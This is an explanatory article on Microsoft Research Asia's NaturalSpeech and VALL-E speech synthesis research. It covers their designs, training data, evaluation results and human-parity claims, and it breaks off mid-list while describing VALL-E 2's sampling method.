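# Microsoft Research Asia's Speech Synthesis Research: NaturalSpeech and VALL-E

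## Before 2023: Speech synthesis at Microsoft Research Asia and the NaturalSpeech system

NaturalSpeech and VALL-E are two families of text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn written text into speech. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and Microsoft's Azure Speech team built them between 2022 and 2024. The first NaturalSpeech system, from May 2022, read English sentences in a single speaker's voice, and listeners rated its speech about as highly as recordings of that speaker. VALL-E, from January 2023, could copy a new speaker's voice from three seconds of audio.

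Microsoft Research Asia began in Beijing, which Microsoft (1998) announced as the site of its first Asian research lab. The announcement listed speech technology among the areas Microsoft's researchers already covered. The lab is now the company's research arm for the Asia-Pacific region, and its *About us* page lists further sites in Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Xu Tan, first author of the NaturalSpeech paper, wrote in *FastSpeech 2*, an article for the lab's website, that the lab's Machine Learning Group had taken up speech research.

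### From text to sound

Most neural TTS systems of the late 2010s worked in three stages, described in *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021). Text analysis spells out items such as numbers ("1989" becomes "nineteen eighty nine") and converts the words into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. An acoustic model then converts the phonemes into a mel-spectrogram, a grid recording the sound's energy in each of (usually) 80 frequency bands, with a new column roughly every hundredth of a second. Finally, a vocoder turns the grid into an audio waveform. Google's Tacotron 2 kept the mel-spectrogram and the vocoder but learned directly from characters instead of phonemes, and *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017) already described its speech as "difficult to distinguish from real human speech".

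Speech synthesis is hard because one sentence has many correct readings. A speaker can stretch a word, pause, or raise the pitch at the end, and the text does not specify which. A model trained to minimise its average error against recordings will drift towards the average of these readings, which sounds flat even when each reading is lively. Tan and colleagues call this over-smoothing in their survey.

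Tacotron 2 was also autoregressive, meaning it generated the spectrogram one step at a time, with each step depending on those before it. That made it slow, and systems of this kind sometimes skipped or repeated words. Ren, Qin and colleagues (2019) introduced *FastSpeech*, which generated every column at once. A parallel system needs to know the length of its output in advance, so they trained a duration predictor to estimate how many columns each phoneme lasts, and repeated each phoneme's internal representation that many times. For example, four phonemes with durations of 2, 2, 3 and 1 become a sequence of eight entries. Multiplying the durations by 1.3 slows the voice down. The training durations came from an autoregressive "teacher" model, whose output FastSpeech also learned to imitate. FastSpeech produced spectrograms about 270 times faster than the teacher and finished audio 38 times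 faster. On 50 sentences chosen to be difficult, full of digits and spelled-out file paths, the teacher skipped or repeated words in 34% and FastSpeech in none.

Imitating a teacher model reduced quality somewhat, because the teacher's speech was plainer than the recordings. In *FastSpeech 2*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2020) dropped the teacher and trained on the recordings themselves. They took durations from a more accurate alignment tool and added predictors for pitch and energy, which governs loudness. During training, the system receives each recording's true pitch and energy, so it has less variation to average over. For new text, it has to use predicted values. Training time fell from 53 hours to 17, and listeners' average rating rose from 3.68 to 3.83 out of 5, against 4.30 for the recordings. But part of the original difficulty moved to the predictors because, as *Varianceflow* (2023)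 points out, the same text can also be spoken with many patterns of pitch and energy.

Each of these experiments used a corpus with one speaker. Zero-shot TTS, here also called "voice cloning", produces speech in the voice of someone absent from the training data, using a short sample and no retraining. The usual method in 2021 was a speaker encoder, a network that converts the sample into a list of numbers describing the voice and passes it to the synthesizer. Tan and colleagues found the idea appealing because it needs no training data from the new speaker, but they judged the quality inadequate, especially for voices unlike those in the training set.

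### Measuring synthetic speech

The mean opinion score (MOS), one of four measures that recur in this research, is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that listeners give to clips they hear one at a time. It depends heavily on the panel. Recordings from the same corpus, LJSpeech, scored 4.41 in the FastSpeech test, 4.30 in the FastSpeech 2 test, and 4.52 and 4.58 in two rounds of testing for NaturalSpeech. Comparing MOS results from different papers therefore reveals little.

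For the comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), listeners hear two versions of a sentence and rate one against the other from -3 to +3, where zero means no preference on average. For the similarity mean opinion score (SMOS), they rate how much a voice resembles the target speaker from 1 to 5, which matters mostly for cloning. Word error rate (WER) requires no listeners. It is the share of words a speech recognizer gets wrong when transcribing the generated audio. WER measures intelligibility, so a dull, mechanical reading can score well. The NaturalSpeech evaluation used MOS and CMOS.

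### How NaturalSpeech works

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalSpeech*, first measured where FastSpeech 2 lost quality. They fed true values into one stage at a time and had listeners compare the results. The vocoder, given the true spectrogram, lowered quality by only 0.04 CMOS relative to the recording. The stage that generates the spectrogram lowered it by 0.15, and using predicted rather than true pitch and duration lowered it by another 0.14. Better training of the phoneme encoder raised it by 0.12. The researchers attributed part of the loss to training each stage on true values when, in use, it receives the previous stage's imperfect output. To address this, they trained a single system to go from phonemes to waveform without an intermediate mel-spectrogram.

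NaturalSpeech is built around a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a compact code and rebuilds the data from it. An encoder converts a recording *x* into a probability distribution over sequences of latent vectors *z*, with one vector for each short slice of sound. The system draws *z* from this distribution, called the posterior *q(z|x)*, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from *z*. A second path starts from the phonemes *y* and predicts another distribution over the same latent vectors, called the prior *p(z|y)*. To read new text, the system draws latent vectors from the prior and passes them to the decoder, without using the speech encoder.

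This works only to the extent that the two distributions match, and initially they are far apart. A string of phonemes carries only the words, without the pitch, pace and emphasis that latent vectors capture from a particular recording. Tan and colleagues added four modules to bring the distributions closer by making the text path more capable and its target simpler.

The researchers first trained NaturalSpeech's phoneme encoder on text alone. They converted 200 million sentences from a news corpus into phonemes, hid 15% of the units, and trained the encoder to fill them in. The units included groups of adjacent phonemes as well as single ones, because only 182 phoneme symbols offer little to learn from. This training taught the encoder patterns of language that 24 hours of transcribed speech could not supply, without extra audio.

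FastSpeech repeats each phoneme a whole number of times, and the training signal cannot pass through that step. NaturalSpeech replaces it with a differentiable duration model, which computes each time slice as a learned, weighted blend of the phoneme representations, with weights that depend on the predicted durations. The duration predictor can then be trained directly on errors in the final audio. Blending also reduces the effect of a wrong duration, and the model uses predicted durations in training, as it does when generating speech.

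NaturalSpeech uses a flow, a network that can run exactly in reverse. The flow runs backwards to convert the complicated latent vectors from speech into simpler ones, *z′*, which the text path can match more easily. It runs forwards to convert the text path's simple prediction into one as complicated as the vectors from speech. Earlier systems trained the flow only in the backward direction and then used it forwards, whereas Tan and colleagues trained it in both directions.

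NaturalSpeech uses the VAE's latent vector *z* to query a memory bank *M* of about a thousand stored vectors, which the researchers initialised by clustering the latent vectors of the training set. An attention mechanism compares *z* with the stored vectors and gives the decoder a weighted mixture of them. So *z* only has to select the right mixture, whereas in an ordinary VAE it has to contain everything the decoder needs. This makes *z* easier to predict from text.

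The whole system trains on the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}$$

The first two pull the paths together. Both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and equals zero when they coincide:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}} = KL[\,q(z'|x)\,\|\,p(z'|y)\,], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}} = KL[\,p(z|y)\,\|\,q(z|x)\,]$$

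The backward loss compares the simplified vectors from speech with the raw prediction from text. The forward loss compares the enriched prediction with the original vectors from speech. Because the divergence is not symmetric, the two losses penalize different errors. The backward loss is large when the text path gives low probability to vectors that real speech produces, and the forward loss is large when the text path produces vectors that real speech would not. Predicted timing never quite matches the recording, so both losses use a form of dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to best align it with the other.

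The other two losses concern the audio:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x\,|\,\text{Attention}(z,M,M))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim p(z'|y)}[\log p(x\,|\,\text{Attention}(f(z'),M,M))]$$

The reconstruction loss trains the decoder to rebuild a recording from that recording's latent vectors. The end-to-end loss is computed on speech generated from text through the flow *f*, the memory bank and the decoder, so that the system is trained the same way it is used. The formulas simplify both losses. For the end-to-end term, the researchers used an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell generated audio from recordings while the synthesizer learns to produce audio that the second network classifies as recorded. The reconstruction term adds comparisons of mel-spectrograms and of the second network's internal features to this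 adversarial loss.

Training took 15,000 passes over the data on eight graphics processors. The first 1,000 passes left out the memory bank and the forward loss to keep training stable, and the last 2,000 adjusted only the duration model. The finished system is small, using 28.7 million parameters when it generates speech. It takes about 0.013 seconds on one processor to produce a second of audio, close to FastSpeech 2's 0.011.

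### The claim of human-level quality

Tan and colleagues defined human-level quality before reporting that they had achieved it. A TTS system reaches this level on a test set if the quality scores of its speech do not differ statistically significantly from those of the corresponding human recordings. Their guidelines specify at least 50 utterances and more than 20 native-speaker judges, who compare each synthesized utterance with its recording side by side. The average CMOS must be close to zero, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether preferences in the two directions balance out, must give a p-value above 0.05.

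The researchers chose CMOS because a listener who hears one clip at a time easily misses small differences. Their results for VITS, a 2021 system that also combines a VAE with a flow, support this. VITS had a MOS of 4.49, against 4.52 for the recordings (p = 0.24), so by that measure it would already have counted as human-level. In the side-by-side CMOS test, listeners preferred the recordings by 0.19 (p = 0.0003). Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends on how sensitive the test is, and choosing CMOS made the test stricter.

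The test material came from LJSpeech, a corpus of 13,100 clips, about 24 hours in total, of one English speaker reading aloud. The researchers trained on 12,500 clips and tested on 50 utterances from outside the training set. Each utterance had 20 judges, one fewer than the researchers' own guideline calls for. They reproduced the older systems themselves and report that their versions match or beat the originals. They gave FastSpeech 2, Glow-TTS and Grad-TTS a newer vocoder, HiFi-GAN.

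| System | MOS | MOS of recordings in the same round | CMOS against recordings | p-value for CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 4.32 | 4.52 | -0.30 | 5.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Glow-TTS | 4.33 | 4.52 | -0.23 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Grad-TTS | 4.37 | 4.52 | -0.23 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| VITS | 4.49 | 4.52 | -0.19 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NaturalSpeech | 4.56 | 4.58 | -0.01 | 0.69 |

In a direct comparison with NaturalSpeech, VITS scored -0.20, which is consistent with the table. The researchers also removed the modules one at a time. Quality fell by 0.12 CMOS without the differentiable duration model, by 0.09 without phoneme pre-training, by 0.09 without the forward half of the flow training, and by 0.06 without the memory bank. They report no significance tests for these figures. The differences are small on a scale from -3 to +3, and the ranking of the modules is probably less reliable than the finding that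 together they closed most of a gap of about 0.2.

The p-value of 0.69 in the main result means that the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. A small panel or careless judges would also tend to produce a high p-value. The usual remedy is an equivalence test, which fixes in advance the largest difference that would not matter and then shows that the true difference is smaller. Tan and colleagues did not report one. Still, the same method detected a gap of 0.19 for VITS, so it could pick up a difference of that size. Judging from the p-values for the older systems, the standard error of a CMOS score is very roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so NaturalSpeech could have a true deficit of up to about 0.1. The uncertainty may be larger, since 20 opinions about the same sentence are not independent. The data support a claim that NaturalSpeech came closer to this speaker's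 recordings than any of the four older systems, and close enough that this panel showed no preference.

The choice of corpus limits the claim more than the statistics do. LJSpeech contains one person reading formal prose. On the system's demonstration page, *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues pair generated clips with recordings of single sentences about discipline in Newgate prison and fibers from a piece of clothing. A listener who hears one such sentence cannot tell whether the emphasis suits the surrounding paragraph, or whether the same intonation returns every few lines. Conversation is harder still, and Tan and colleagues had observed in their 2021 survey that TTS training recordings usually leave out the pauses, repetitions and changes of speed of casual talk.

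Some clips in LJSpeech have an odd rhythm, and the researchers let judges exclude them. This was a conservative choice, because it removed the human readings that were easiest for NaturalSpeech to beat. In a test without exclusions, the system scored +0.09, meaning that listeners slightly preferred the synthetic voice. The exclusions lowered the score by 0.10, about as much as most of the modules changed it, but Tan and colleagues do not report how many recordings the judges excluded. "Human-level" here therefore means that the system matched one reader's better recordings.

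The researchers claimed only that their system's quality was statistically indistinguishable from recordings on this dataset, not that it could surpass or replace humans. They expected the techniques to work for other languages, speakers and styles, but had not tested this. They left expressive voices, long audiobooks and singing to future work.

NaturalSpeech could not clone a voice because it had no input for a sample of another speaker. Its speech encoder operated only during training, and its decoder was trained on one reader's recordings. Adding a voice would have required a new set of recordings and another round of training, a step that VALL-E made unnecessary eight months later.

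## January 2023: VALL-E copies a voice from three seconds of speech

VALL-E can copy a new voice without further training because it treats a recording of the speaker as the beginning of a sequence and continues it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, took this approach from text models such as GPT-3, which predict each piece of text from everything before it. To apply it to speech, they first had to turn sound into a sequence of symbols. Earlier systems, including NaturalSpeech, had mostly predicted continuous values instead.

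Digital audio is a very long sequence of numbers. At 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, a model would have to choose among 65,536 values 24,000 times to produce one second of sound. Wang and colleagues instead used codes from a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into codes and rebuilds the audio from them. They credit AudioLM, a Google system from 2022, with using such codes to continue a spoken recording. AudioLM took no text as input, so a user could not choose the words in the output.

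### Turning sound into codes

VALL-E uses EnCodec, a codec that Défossez, Copet and colleagues at Meta introduced in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022) to store and transmit audio with fewer bits. Its encoder shortens the signal in four stages, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, or 320 in all, so the 24,000 samples in one second of audio become 75 vectors. A quantizer then replaces each vector with entries from codebooks, which are fixed lists of numbered vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from those entries. Défossez and colleagues trained the encoder, quantizer and decoder together, using reconstruction losses and an adversarial loss much like the one in NaturalSpeech.

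Each codebook has 1,024 entries. That is too few to represent the variety of speech, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, so EnCodec uses several codebooks in succession. The quantizer picks the entry in the first codebook closest to the vector *z* and subtracts it. What remains is the residual, the part of *z* that the first entry missed. The quantizer then picks the entry in the second codebook closest to this residual, subtracts again, and continues through the remaining codebooks. Writing $e_k$ for the entry picked from codebook *k*, and $r_k$ for the residual it has to match:

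$$r_1 = z, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - e_k, \qquad \hat{z} = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_8$$

The sum $\hat{z}$ goes to the decoder. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors are single numbers, and the first codebook holds whole numbers, the second tenths and the third hundredths. To encode 6.37, the first codebook supplies 6, leaving 0.37. The closest entry in the second is 0.4, leaving -0.03, which the third supplies. EnCodec's entries are learned rather than evenly spaced, but its corrections also tend to get smaller. Eight codebooks store 8,192 vectors in total, and choosing one entry from each gives about 10²⁴ possible combinations.

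VALL-E represents ten seconds of audio as a table with 750 rows, one for each time step, and 8 columns, one for each codebook. A three-second sample becomes a table of 225 by 8. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so each code takes 10 bits. The codes therefore amount to 6,000 bits a second, one sixty-fourth the rate of the uncompressed audio.

The codes also contain patterns that a language model can learn. Défossez and colleagues trained a small model to predict the codes and used its predictions to compress them by up to a further 40%.

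### Filling the table

Wang and colleagues divided the work between two transformers, the type of network behind most text language models. An autoregressive model writes the first column, one code at a time from top to bottom. A parallel model then fills the other seven columns in seven passes, producing a whole column in each pass. If *C* is the table of codes to generate, *y* the phonemes and $\tilde{C}$ the codes of the acoustic prompt, the short recording of the target speaker, then the probability of the whole table is:

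$$p(C \mid y, \tilde{C}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_{t,1} \mid c_{<t,1}, \tilde{c}_{:,1}, y)\; \prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_{:,j} \mid c_{:,<j}, \tilde{C}, y)$$

The first product describes the autoregressive model. Each factor is the probability of the code at time step *t* in column 1, given the earlier codes in that column ($c_{<t,1}$), the first column of the prompt ($\tilde{c}_{:,1}$) and the phonemes. *T* is the number of time steps. The second product describes the parallel model. Each factor is the probability of all the codes in column *j*, given every column to its left ($c_{:,<j}$), all eight columns of the prompt and the phonemes. The parallel model picks each code independently of the others in the same column.

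This division follows from the way residual quantization orders information. The first column holds the broad properties of the sound, including much of the speaker's identity, and the later columns add progressively finer detail. Wang and colleagues thought that predicting durations in advance, as FastSpeech does, would be hard across thousands of speakers who talk at different speeds. An autoregressive model avoids this by generating codes until it produces an end marker. The first column therefore sets the length, and the remaining columns can be generated without going step by step. Ten seconds of speech take about 750 steps and seven passes, compared with 6,000 steps if all the codes were generated one by one.

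The autoregressive model chooses each code at random according to the predicted probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that beam search, a common method that looks for the most likely sequence, could send the model into an endless loop. Random choice also varies the rhythm or emphasis of a sentence each time. In one example, two versions of "I must do something about it" differ in how strongly they stress "must". Picking one possible reading also avoids over-smoothing. The parallel model takes the most likely code at each position.

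### Why cloning needs no retraining

To clone a voice, a user supplies a three-second recording, its transcript and the new text. VALL-E converts both texts to phonemes and puts the transcript's phonemes before those of the new text. EnCodec converts the recording into its 225 by 8 table, and the first column becomes the opening of the sequence. The autoregressive model continues from step 226 with codes for the new words, as if the speaker were partway through a longer text. The parallel model then fills in the detail, using the recording's full table as a reference, and EnCodec's decoder turns the result into sound.

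The model continues in the same voice because it was trained on clips of 10 to 20 seconds, in which the voice rarely changes. Using the opening seconds of a clip therefore reduced the network's errors in predicting the codes that followed. Wang and colleagues did not mark off a prompt when training the autoregressive model, since a beginning of any length serves as a prompt for the rest of the clip. For the parallel model, they used a random three-second segment of the same recording as the prompt. When the model is used, the prompt provides the information about the speaker, and the network's parameters stay the same for every voice.

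When the prompt had an echo, VALL-E's speech did too, while the baseline system produced clean speech. VALL-E could also copy the prompt's emotion, although it had not been trained on recordings labelled by emotion. Microsoft's demonstration page, *VALL-E Family*, has samples with angry, sleepy, neutral, amused and disgusted prompts. The evidence for both effects consists of samples like these, and the paper gives no scores for either.

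### Training data

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on LibriLight, a collection of about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by around 7,000 people. That is 2,500 times the audio in LJSpeech, and a hundred times the 600 hours they give as the upper limit for earlier systems. LibriLight has no transcripts, so they made them with a speech recognizer trained on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. They accepted that some of the text would be wrong and some of the audio noisy, because they expected the amount and variety of speech to make up for it. A revised version of the paper, published in an IEEE journal in 2025, reports training on 50,000 hours from a labelled version of the same collection, according to the first page as reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin.

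### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, which they considered the best zero-shot system available. They used two sets of recordings, neither of which included speakers from VALL-E's training data. One was LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook readings, and the automatic tests used 2.2 hours of it. The other was VCTK, which has 108 speakers with various accents. The listening tests used three-second prompts and one sentence from each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers. Twelve native speakers gave the CMOS ratings and six gave the SMOS ratings.

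| Test set | Measure | YourTTS | VALL-E | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | WER | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| LibriSpeech | Speaker similarity, automatic | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| LibriSpeech | SMOS | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| LibriSpeech | CMOS relative to VALL-E | -0.12 | 0 | +0.17 |
| VCTK | SMOS | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| VCTK | CMOS relative to VALL-E | -0.23 | 0 | -0.04 |

A network built to verify speakers' identities calculates the automatic similarity score, which runs from -1 to 1. It compares the generated speech with the prompt after EnCodec has compressed and rebuilt the prompt. VALL-E's output passes through the same decoder, which may raise its score slightly, but the listeners also found that its voices were much closer to the LibriSpeech speakers than YourTTS's voices were.

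VALL-E made its largest advance in speaker similarity. On LibriSpeech, its SMOS was 0.93 above that of YourTTS and within the margins of error of the score for real recordings. The gain in naturalness was smaller. Listeners preferred VALL-E to YourTTS by 0.12 points, and preferred the recordings to VALL-E by 0.17. VALL-E's speech was also still much less intelligible than human speech. The recognizer got about one word in 17 wrong, compared with one in 45 for the recordings.

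On VCTK, the listeners rated VALL-E 0.04 above the recordings in naturalness, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the difference was not statistically significant. They reported no p-value and used only twelve listeners, while the NaturalSpeech guidelines require more than twenty. The recordings were also a weaker standard here. Wang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to VCTK's shorter sentences and to background noise in some of the recordings.

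On speaker similarity, however, VALL-E scored 3.81 on VCTK and the recordings 4.29, a gap several times the margin of error of about 0.09. Listeners could thus find a clip as natural as a recording but a less convincing match for the speaker. VALL-E scored only 0.11 higher than YourTTS, although YourTTS had the advantage of having trained on 49 of the 60 speakers. Across all 108 speakers, VALL-E's automatic similarity score rose from 0.382 with a three-second prompt to 0.484 with a ten-second one.

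These comparisons cannot separate the effect of VALL-E's new design from that of its much larger training set. Wang and colleagues concluded that the field had underestimated the value of simply adding more data, but they did not test this by training VALL-E on a smaller collection or YourTTS on a larger one.

The researchers tested what the prompts contribute by removing the acoustic prompt from the autoregressive model while keeping it for the parallel model. Automatic speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but the WER stayed at 5.9%. So the voice depends heavily on the codes at the start of the first column, while the words come from the phonemes.

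In a further experiment, the parallel model received the true first column of each recording and filled in the other seven. Without either prompt, its WER was 19.6%. With both, its WER was 2.8% and its similarity was 0.732, close to the scores for real speech. Most of VALL-E's shortfall on LibriSpeech therefore seems to arise when the autoregressive model generates the first column.

The faults that Wang and colleagues acknowledge fit this reading. VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, which they blamed on its autoregressive part. FastSpeech had removed this problem, and VALL-E gained its flexibility partly by bringing it back. They also thought the training data covered accents poorly, and pointed to the lower similarity scores on VCTK. Audiobooks are mostly in one style, reading aloud, so conversation was largely untested. Wang and colleagues expected larger models and more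 data to almost solve zero-shot TTS.

Later systems have surpassed these 2023 results. In *VALL-E 2*, an article for the lab's website, Liu attributes the original's unreliability to random sampling and its slowness to step-by-step generation, and presents a 2024 successor that reduces both problems. *Pseudo-Autoregressive Neural Codec Language Models for Efficient Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) describes PALLE, another codec language model. On LibriSpeech, it outperformed several recent systems trained on much more data in quality, speaker similarity and intelligibility, and generated speech up to ten times faster.

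### Who made VALL-E

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) lists thirteen authors and gives their affiliation only as "Microsoft". Microsoft's record of the paper, dated 5 January 2023, is labelled with the code for Microsoft Research Asia, and Liu credits researchers at that lab with developing VALL-E.

Shujie Liu, one of the paper's thirteen authors, joined the Beijing lab in July 2012 and moved to Hong Kong in October 2024, according to the Microsoft Research staff profile *Shujie Liu*, so Liu was in Beijing when VALL-E appeared. Microsoft Research also places Furu Wei, the last author, in Beijing, in the lab's Natural Language Computing group, where Yu Wu and Long Zhou also worked. The team also included Jinyu Li, who has worked for Microsoft in Redmond, in the United States, since 2008. The 2025 journal version gives university addresses in China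 for Chengyi Wang, Sanyuan Chen and Ziqiang Zhang. It lists the other ten, including Liu and Wei, under Microsoft's Redmond headquarters, so those addresses do not show where people worked.

Xu Tan, who led NaturalSpeech from the lab's Machine Learning Group, is not an author of VALL-E. Yanqing Liu, Lei He and Sheng Zhao co-wrote both papers, but the design in the VALL-E paper uses none of NaturalSpeech's components. It has no flow, memory bank, duration model or variational autoencoder trained for the task, and its codec came from Meta. The paper cites five works that Tan co-wrote, including FastSpeech and the 2021 survey, but not NaturalSpeech. VALL-E was therefore a separate line of research with some of the same people. The teams later overlapped more, and Tan co-wrote the 2024 successor, *VALL-E 2*, with Chen, Liu and colleagues.

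## 2023 and 2024: NaturalSpeech 2 and 3, VALL-E 2 and the claim of human parity

VALL-E skipped and repeated words, and two groups of Microsoft researchers tried to fix this over the next year and a half. Xu Tan's group, which had built NaturalSpeech, rejected step-by-step generation, while the VALL-E group kept its language model but changed how the model chooses each code. By June 2024 both groups had reported cloned speech as good as human recordings.

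### NaturalSpeech 2: continuous vectors and diffusion

In *NaturalSpeech 2*, which first appeared in April 2023, Shen, Ju and colleagues (2024) blamed the faults on generating codes one by one. Each code depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake affects everything after it, and a longer sequence leaves more room for mistakes. A codec that uses one code per time slice keeps the sequence short but loses fine detail, while one that uses several keeps the detail but multiplies the number of predictions. VALL-E's split between two models shortens the slow one-by-one stage, but the first model's errors carry over to the second.

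NaturalSpeech 2 also has a codec with residual codebooks, 16 of them, but it adds the 16 entries for each slice and treats the sum as one vector of continuous values, rather than predicting the entries one after another. Ten seconds of speech therefore become 800 vectors, however many codebooks the codec has.

A diffusion model generates all of these vectors together. During training, the researchers mix the true vectors $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

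$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^t \beta_s\, ds\right)$$

*t* runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta_s$ controls how fast noise replaces the speech. With the paper's settings, $\alpha_1$ is about 0.007, so almost none of the speech remains at the end. The network learns to estimate $z_0$ from the noisy version. To produce new speech, the system starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of 150 steps. Every step revises the whole utterance, so later steps can correct earlier errors.

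As in FastSpeech 2, predictors set each phoneme's duration and pitch, and the diffusion model works from these predictions. Because the timing of every phoneme is set before any audio is generated, the model is unlikely to skip or repeat a word.

To teach the system to follow an acoustic prompt, Shen and colleagues cut a random segment out of each training recording and had the model generate the rest. The duration and pitch predictors use the encoded segment directly. The diffusion model receives only a summary of 32 vectors, because the full encoded segment revealed too much detail and made the output worse. Removing the prompt from the duration and pitch predictors left the words correct but worsened the intonation and lowered quality by 0.45 CMOS. Unlike VALL-E, the system doesn't need a transcript of the prompt.

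NaturalSpeech 2 has 435 million parameters and was trained on 44,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 5,500 people. With 30 hours of songs added to the training data, it could also sing in the voice of someone who had supplied only speech, if given the melody and timing.

### NaturalSpeech 3: separating the parts of speech

A codec's vectors combine what someone says, how they say it and who they are. *NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate these to make each one easier to generate. Its codec, FACodec, uses six codes for every 12.5 milliseconds of sound: one for prosody (here mainly pitch), two for content (the phonemes) and three for acoustic detail. It represents timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognizable, with a single vector for the whole recording.

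Labelling the codes in this way does not keep the information apart, so the researchers enforced the separation with four techniques:

- **Bottleneck.** The codec squeezes each stream down to eight numbers per slice before choosing codes, which leaves little room for information that belongs elsewhere.
- **Supervision.** The prosody codes have to predict pitch, the content codes have to predict phonemes, and the timbre vector has to identify the speaker.
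- **Gradient reversal.** A classifier tries to recover forbidden information, such as pitch from the content codes, and training adjusts the codec in whatever direction makes the classifier do worse.
- **Detail dropout.** Training randomly removes the acoustic-detail codes. Without this, the codec tended to smuggle content and prosody into them.

Ju and colleagues tested the separation by giving one person's recording another person's timbre vector. The resulting speech scored 0.86 on an automatic measure of similarity to the new speaker. Without the bottleneck, it scored 0.73 and sounded like a blend of the two people. The codec does not represent background noise separately, which the researchers list as a limitation.

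NaturalSpeech 3 generates durations, prosody, content and acoustic detail in that order, using the earlier parts as input for the later ones. Since most of these are codes rather than continuous values, its diffusion model hides codes instead of adding noise. It starts with every code hidden and predicts them all. It then keeps the highest-confidence predictions, hides the rest and repeats, for four rounds per part. NaturalSpeech 3 takes the timbre vector directly from the prompt, so a user can combine the timbre of one recording with the prosody of another.

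The researchers trained the main version on the 60,000 hours of LibriLight. They also trained 500-million-parameter versions on different amounts of data and tested them on 30 clips of their own. WER fell from 3.94% with 1,000 hours to 3.03% with 60,000 and 2.11% with 200,000. Doubling the model to a billion parameters lowered it to 1.71%.

### How the NaturalSpeech systems compared with VALL-E

Microsoft had not released VALL-E's code, and both papers used versions that Tan's group rebuilt. The table gives the LibriSpeech results, and CMOS is measured relative to the new system in each test.

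| Test | System | WER | SMOS | CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalSpeech 2 | Recordings | 1.94% | 4.27 | +0.04 |
| | VALL-E, rebuilt | 5.72% | 3.92 | -0.29 |
| | NaturalSpeech 2 | 2.01% | 4.06 | 0 |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | Recordings | 1.94% | 3.85 | +0.08 |
| | VALL-E, rebuilt | 6.11% | 3.46 | -0.60 |
| | NaturalSpeech 3 | 1.81% | 4.01 | 0 |

The rebuilt versions seem to represent the original's intelligibility fairly, since their WER is close to its 5.9%. To check naturalness, Shen and colleagues took eight LibriSpeech samples from VALL-E's demonstration page, and listeners preferred NaturalSpeech 2 by 0.27. Only twelve people gave the CMOS ratings in each test, on 20 LibriSpeech utterances.

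The evidence on skipped words is stronger. Shen and colleagues reused the 50 difficult sentences from the FastSpeech test. Their rebuilt VALL-E made errors in 25 of them, skipping words in 22 and repeating words in 8, while NaturalSpeech 2 made none. NaturalSpeech 2 was also about 12 times faster than the rebuilt VALL-E, and NaturalSpeech 3 about 15 times faster.

In one experiment, Ju and colleagues gave VALL-E their own codec and had it generate the prosody codes step by step and the rest in parallel. Listeners preferred this hybrid to the ordinary version by 0.24, and automatic similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.57, but WER fell only from 6.11% to 5.60%. The better codec therefore improved the voice but did little for the missing words, which supports the argument that step-by-step generation caused them.

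### VALL-E 2: changing how the model chooses

The VALL-E group had meanwhile extended its system in other ways. *Speak Foreign Languages with Your Own Voice* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E X, which was trained on about 70,000 hours of English and Chinese. It could speak one language in the voice of someone recorded in the other, and it used a language label to reduce the foreign accent. *VALL-E R* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made the model track which phoneme it was on and allowed it only to stay there or move to the next. This prevents skipping but requires training data with every phoneme aligned to the audio.

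VALL-E 2, from June 2024, needs no such alignment. Chen, Liu and colleagues, now including Tan, focused on how VALL-E picks codes. VALL-E drew them at random, so it occasionally picked a very unlikely one and its output went wrong. The usual remedy is nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked codes whose probabilities add up to a chosen value *v*. But with a small *v*, VALL-E could fall silent and never resume. Han and colleagues explain that, with less randomness, the model tends to predict silence because it is the safest choice, and gets stuck in a loop.

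Repetition-aware sampling switches between the two methods at each step:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next code.
2. The system draws one code by nucleus sampling.
3. It works out what share of the previous ten codes are identical to the one it drew.
4. If that share is above 0.1, it discards the code and draws again from the full range of probabilities. Otherwise it keeps the code.

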